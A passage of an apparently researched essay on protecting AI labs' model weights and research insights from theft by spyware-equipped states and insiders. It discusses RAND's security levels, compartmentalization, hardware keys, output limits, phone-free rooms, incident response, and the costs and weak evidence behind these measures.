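| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million | No direct reading of the weights | Formal compartments; no personal devices for research |
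| 4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Output limits built into hardware | Separate encryption for each compartment |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | Extreme isolation | No remote work; government-style vetting |

Insiders are in the third class because they start with access to the company, even though they usually have less money and skill than a criminal syndicate.

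To decide which measures belong at each level, RAND listed 38 attack vectors for stealing weights, in nine categories: running unauthorised code, misusing real login details, breaking the access controls, going around them, exploiting weaknesses specific to AI, gaining unusual access to data or networks, getting physical access, attacking suppliers, and recruiting or pressuring people. Experts helped rate, from 1 to 5, how feasible each vector was for each class of attacker. A measure generally first appears at the lowest level where the attackers score above 1 on the vector it is meant to stop. Eight of the vectors are probably feasible only for the top two classes.

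Spyware on a phone falls into several of these categories, so a lab can't deal with it by strengthening only one kind of defence. RAND likewise points out that a thief can still take weights from a forgotten, poorly protected copy when the rest of the system is secure.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues keep the same classes of attacker in their 2026 study but set out separate insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5), which add to the measures for weights. A lab that thinks thieves are more likely to go after its weights can aim for level 4 for weights and level 2 for insights, for example.

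The main difference is compartmentalization, which means dividing the research so that each person can see only part of it. A lab has to do this for insights because it can't put them behind a few guarded interfaces, as it can with weights. At ISL2, managers share sensitive work only with those who need it. At ISL3, the lab defines formal compartments with code names and lists of authorized people, and its login systems enforce those lists. At ISL4, each compartment has its own encryption keys, so breaking into one doesn't open the others. At ISL5, people who work in one of the most sensitive compartments have no access to the rest.

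### Where a spyware customer belongs on the scale

A government that relies on commercial spyware is hard to place on the OC scale because it is much better at attacking phones than anything else. RAND cites NSO as an example of a private company that for years let its customers run spyware on any iPhone in the world. That capability matches a leading state group's, so the customer belongs in OC4 for attacks on phones only.

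The price of the spyware is less helpful for deciding which OC level an attack belongs to. Intellexa's €8 million package would use up most of an OC4 budget, but a single infection costs far less than the $1 million budget for OC3. RAND cautions against judging an attack by its full cost when the attacker has already paid for the tools.

The same customer may be fairly weak beyond the phone. RAND distinguishes attackers who have a couple of zero-days from those who have dozens and can defeat several defences in a row. Buying access to phones gives a spyware customer no special ability to break into a lab's servers. It may also lack 100 specialists who could spend a year attacking the lab. OC4 attackers can draw on state powers such as legal cover and the interception of communications, but a small country has these powers mostly at home, not in California.

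A lab should therefore plan for an OC4 attacker on employees' phones and an OC3 attacker everywhere else. A state with strong hackers of its own stays in OC4 or OC5 even if it also buys spyware. Criminals using a second-hand kit such as Coruna probably belong in OC2 or OC3.

This makes level 3 a sensible minimum. Its measures against insiders also help against spyware, because someone who controls an employee's phone has some of that employee's access. RAND notes that reducing the risk from insiders also reduces the risk from outsiders who get into employees' devices. A lab would need level 4 if it expected the customer's intelligence service to recruit staff or attack the servers as well.

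### Login keys and managed phones

A hardware login key is a small device that an employee plugs in or taps to prove who they are. At SL2, RAND requires one for anything that involves the weights or their security, and requires it again after a short period, such as 60 seconds. SL1 allows codes sent by text message or generated by an app, which are weaker against spyware because they appear on the phone. Attackers can also get past these methods through simple deception, as one did with an authentication app at Uber in 2022.

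Hardware keys stop an attacker who has an employee's password and controls their phone from starting a new login elsewhere. They don't protect accounts the phone is already logged in to or hide messages on its screen. The key also has to be separate from the phone, because the lab loses much of the benefit if the phone serves as the key.

Management software gives a lab some control over the phones its staff use for work. In the scheme proposed by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, a lab at ISL2 uses this software to enforce encryption, screen locks and updates, and to erase phones remotely. At ISL3, staff can't use personal devices for AI research. At ISL4, phones used for research must run in a hardened mode such as Lockdown Mode.

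RAND's deadlines for installing updates get shorter at each security level. Company devices have about two weeks at SL1. Employees' devices have seven days to install security updates at SL2, and two days to install critical ones at SL3. From SL2 on, a device that misses the deadline loses access to the lab's systems, which would have shut out phones vulnerable to Coruna's later users.

If the lab owns the phone, it can also investigate more easily, because it can send the phone to an examiner without first negotiating over the employee's personal data. But the employee probably still has a private phone, and a work policy doesn't stop spyware on that phone from recording conversations about work.

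### Need-to-know access and joint approval

Need-to-know access reduces what an attacker can read from one phone, but the benefit shrinks as more phones are infected. Suppose a lab has 20 secret methods and each researcher can open four of them, chosen at random. An attacker who infects one phone can read 20% of the methods. With three phones the average rises to about 49% (1 − 0.8³), and with ten to about 89%. If three researchers share the same four methods, infecting all three phones still exposes only 20%, but a well-informed attacker would choose people from different teams. Need-to-know access therefore works best if the lab also detects infections before the attacker reaches several teams.

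An internal AI assistant can undo this work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a coding assistant with access to all of a company's code may reveal parts of it to people who aren't allowed to open those files. If employees can use such an assistant on their phones, spyware could give an attacker the assistant's access as well as the employee's. A lab can prevent this by giving the assistant only the permissions of the person using it.

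Joint approval prevents an attacker from taking the most damaging actions with only one person's login. RAND's SL3 requires two people to approve changes to sensitive code, and several people, including a senior executive, to approve any new copy of the full weights. SL4 adds a delay of at least 24 hours before a change to the software that controls access to the weights can take effect. Without the delay, an attacker who controlled several employees' devices could propose a change, approve it and have it take effect overnight.

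From ISL4 up, nobody may open the most sensitive insights alone. This rule doesn't help once researchers discuss a document near a phone.

### Limits on data leaving the servers

Because model weights are so large, a lab can make them very slow to steal. Under one of RAND's options at SL3, researchers can run any code they like on the weights but can take out only a limited amount of data. RAND suggests one gigabyte a month for each researcher, with no more than 50 accounts.

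For a one-terabyte model, a thief with one account would need 1,000 months, or about 83 years. With all 50 accounts, the theft would take 20 months. A thief might settle for a compressed copy, so RAND tells labs to assume that four bits per weight would be enough. If the original uses 16 bits per weight, the copy would be 250 gigabytes, and the 50 accounts could remove it in five months.

These allowances conflict with another of RAND's suggestions for the same option, to keep total output below 1% of the size of the weights each year. For this model, that would be ten gigabytes a year for everyone combined, and even the compressed copy would take 25 years to steal. The stricter limit is much safer against a group of compromised accounts, but either limit works well against one employee with an infected phone.

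At SL4, the limit covers every network connection to the protected servers and is built into the hardware, so an attacker who takes over the software can't raise it. For example, the lab might use cables that can carry only a little data. RAND's experts argued heatedly about output limits. Some thought them extremely useful and not very disruptive, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work.

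Output limits do almost nothing for insights, since 50,000 lines of training code would use up only 0.2% of one researcher's monthly allowance.

### Rooms without phones

Leaving phones outside a meeting room stops spyware on them from recording the meeting, even if it uses a zero-day that defenders haven't discovered. RAND's security level 4 (SL4) bans phones from the area around the machines that store the weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues have a matching rule for insights, which also starts at level 4 but exempts company-managed phones.

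Restricting phones near sensitive work can protect passwords as well as conversations. RAND cites a 2023 experiment in which researchers could often identify a password from the sound of typing, recorded by a phone's microphone. Hardware login keys make a password stolen this way less useful, so a lab should use both measures.

A phone-free room is much cheaper than an isolated data centre. The lab needs lockers, someone to enforce the rule, and a landline for urgent calls, such as those from a child's school. But the room does little good if researchers continue the discussion over lunch with their phones on the table.

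### When an employee receives a warning

Apple sends its threat notifications to the phone's owner, so the lab depends on the employee to report them. RAND recommends making it "very easy and blameless" to report a lost or stolen device, and the same should apply to reporting a threat notification. An employee who expects to lose access to a project or become a suspect has good reason to keep quiet.

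Once the lab knows, it can disconnect the phone from its systems, end the phone's open logins and have it examined. It can also list the chats and documents that the phone could open and warn the other people in them. One team needs to be clearly responsible for all this, to avoid a delay like the one at LastPass in 2022. RAND expects a lab at SL2 to have qualified responders on call at all times.

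The lab should also offer to have relatives' phones examined and promise that the examiner will report only on spyware and leave private messages alone. Without that promise, an employee with something to hide might fear the lab as much as the attacker, which would make blackmail easier.

These measures can cut short the surveillance and let the lab identify which methods a competitor may now know, but they can't take back a conversation that an attacker has already heard.

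### What the labs say they do

In 2024, RAND noted that AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had begun to publish policies that tie security to the risks of their models. These policies did not yet include concrete plans for security measures. Much of what the public knows about the companies' more recent measures comes from a Financial Times investigation in November 2026, which Constantin (2026) summarised in *OpenAI reportedly hires from the CIA as foreign spies target AI labs*.

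OpenAI closes off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces". It keeps private meeting rooms in a separate area from public ones, with different entry rules. It has also hired from the CIA. Its head of corporate security, Aristedes Mahairas, spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, and its board includes Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency.

Anthropic has recruited from US intelligence for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own staff. It told a newspaper that it vets personnel strictly, controls access and monitors for insider risk. Its national security advisory council includes David Cohen, who was twice deputy director of the CIA. In its securities filing, Anthropic warns that state-backed actors and competitors could pressure staff after they are hired.

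Meta's Superintelligence Lab occupies a building in Menlo Park that other employees can't enter. Even senior vice-presidents need approval before they visit.

These measures resemble parts of ISL3, which includes formal compartments and screening of new staff. But they don't show that any of the companies has reached that level, because each level requires a long list of measures and a phrase such as "access controls" could describe almost any of them. The companies also have good reason to keep the details secret. Turnstiles and restricted buildings help against a colleague with a recording device, but an authorised employee can still carry an infected phone inside unless the lab also restricts phones.

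### Level 5

In 2024, RAND concluded that no lab could yet reach SL5 and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. One version of SL5 keeps the weights on a network with no connection to the outside world and lets no more than 50 gigabytes of data leave each month. Another stores the weights inside tamper-proof hardware made for AI models, which developers would first have to create.

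Brass-Gershovich and colleagues go further in controlling people and buildings at ISL5. Staff would need a government security clearance or equivalent vetting, and could discuss the protected insights only in approved places. They could not work on those insights remotely, would face travel restrictions, and might have to live on site. The buildings would meet the standard that US intelligence agencies use for their most sensitive information.

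RAND presents its levels as a rough guide, not a formal standard. A separate SL5 standard from 2026 also includes personnel and facility controls, and has a horizon of 2028 to 2029. That leaves little time for construction. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that building and accrediting specialised facilities can take years, and they advise labs that may need them to start planning now.

A lab doesn't need all of this to defend against a government whose main tool is bought spyware. Level 5 is meant for operations by the world's most capable states, with about 1,000 people and up to $1 billion. Some of its measures would also defeat phone spyware, and a lab can adopt those without the rest. For example, it can keep phones out of a room without asking researchers to live next to it.

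### What the measures cost

Security measures slow research from security level 3 (SL3) on. RAND would have security staff review sensitive actions before they go ahead, which can cause significant delays. RAND also acknowledges that popular tools for debugging models and studying their inner workings need full access to the weights, which SL3 forbids. Those tools are important for safety research, so protecting a model from theft could also make it harder to understand. SL3 also calls for a security team of at least two dozen people or 5% of the staff, whichever is larger, which would be 100 people at a company of 2,000.

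Compartments have less visible drawbacks. Two teams might repeat the same failed experiment because neither is allowed to tell the other about it. Researchers also often make progress by combining ideas from different areas, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept that keeping people in one compartment makes this particularly difficult. The experts they consulted mostly agreed that strict security was expensive but necessary against strong attackers. They disagreed about whether it was worth the expense at a particular company.

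Monitoring intrudes on employees' lives well beyond their work. At ISL4, a security team combines records of building entry, travel to high-risk places, unusual meetings and the content of communications. The lab also reviews papers and social media posts that might touch on sensitive work, and may search bags when people leave secure areas. Employees could reasonably wonder how this monitoring differs from the surveillance the lab wants to protect them from, and they might avoid the security team when they most need its help.

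The burden would fall unevenly by nationality. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would limit access at ISL5 to people cleared by a single country, such as the United States, and rule out routine sharing with foreign staff. That would exclude many researchers regardless of their conduct. Informal suspicion could also spread at lower levels, especially after cases like those of Linwei Ding and Abdulrahman Alfozan.

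Citizenship is a poor guide to who will betray an employer. Robert Hanssen, an American FBI agent who spied for Moscow, said his motive was money. Peter Williams, who sold Trenchant's exploits to a Russian broker, came from Australia, a close American ally. Spyware doesn't depend on the loyalty of the phone's owner. A researcher with family in an authoritarian country may be easier to threaten, which is a reason to offer more help. If the lab treats such people as suspects, they will be less willing to report a spyware warning or a threat.

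### How good is the evidence?

Most of these recommendations rest on expert judgement. RAND interviewed 32 specialists and found real cases of most of the attack vectors. Those cases are good evidence that the attacks are possible, but much weaker evidence that a particular set of measures would stop them. The experts also disagreed widely about the top security levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

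The study of insights has a similar weakness. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked specialists whether each attack was feasible and whether it could be mitigated, then compared the answers to find levels that seemed too weak or too strong. This is a reasonable way to organise opinions, but it doesn't show how many thefts the measures prevent.

RAND cites a US Defense Department report which found that, in almost 40% of cases where employees were convicted of taking data, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. This gives some support for making concerns easy to report, but the figure covers only people who were caught and does not measure how many innocent colleagues seemed suspicious. RAND also notes that tests of employees' integrity can deter misconduct, though it is unclear how well they predict it.

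Restrictions like those of ISL3 are at least practical, since defence contractors already work with them. But American intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft have all suffered serious breaches despite spending heavily on security. Those failures don't show that the measures are useless, because nobody can count the thefts they prevented.

The case for output limits and phone-free rooms depends less on opinion. If an output limit covers every connection, a lab can calculate the minimum time a theft would take with simple arithmetic. A phone kept far enough from a meeting can't record it. The uncertainty is whether a lab applies these rules without exceptions.

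Labs could test how much research a compromised phone exposes. At SL3, RAND recommends giving an outside team an employee's login details and asking it to act as an insider. A lab could also give the team an ordinary employee's unlocked work phone, with the employee's consent, and have it list the research it can read. Repeating the test after each security change would show whether the team can read less than before.
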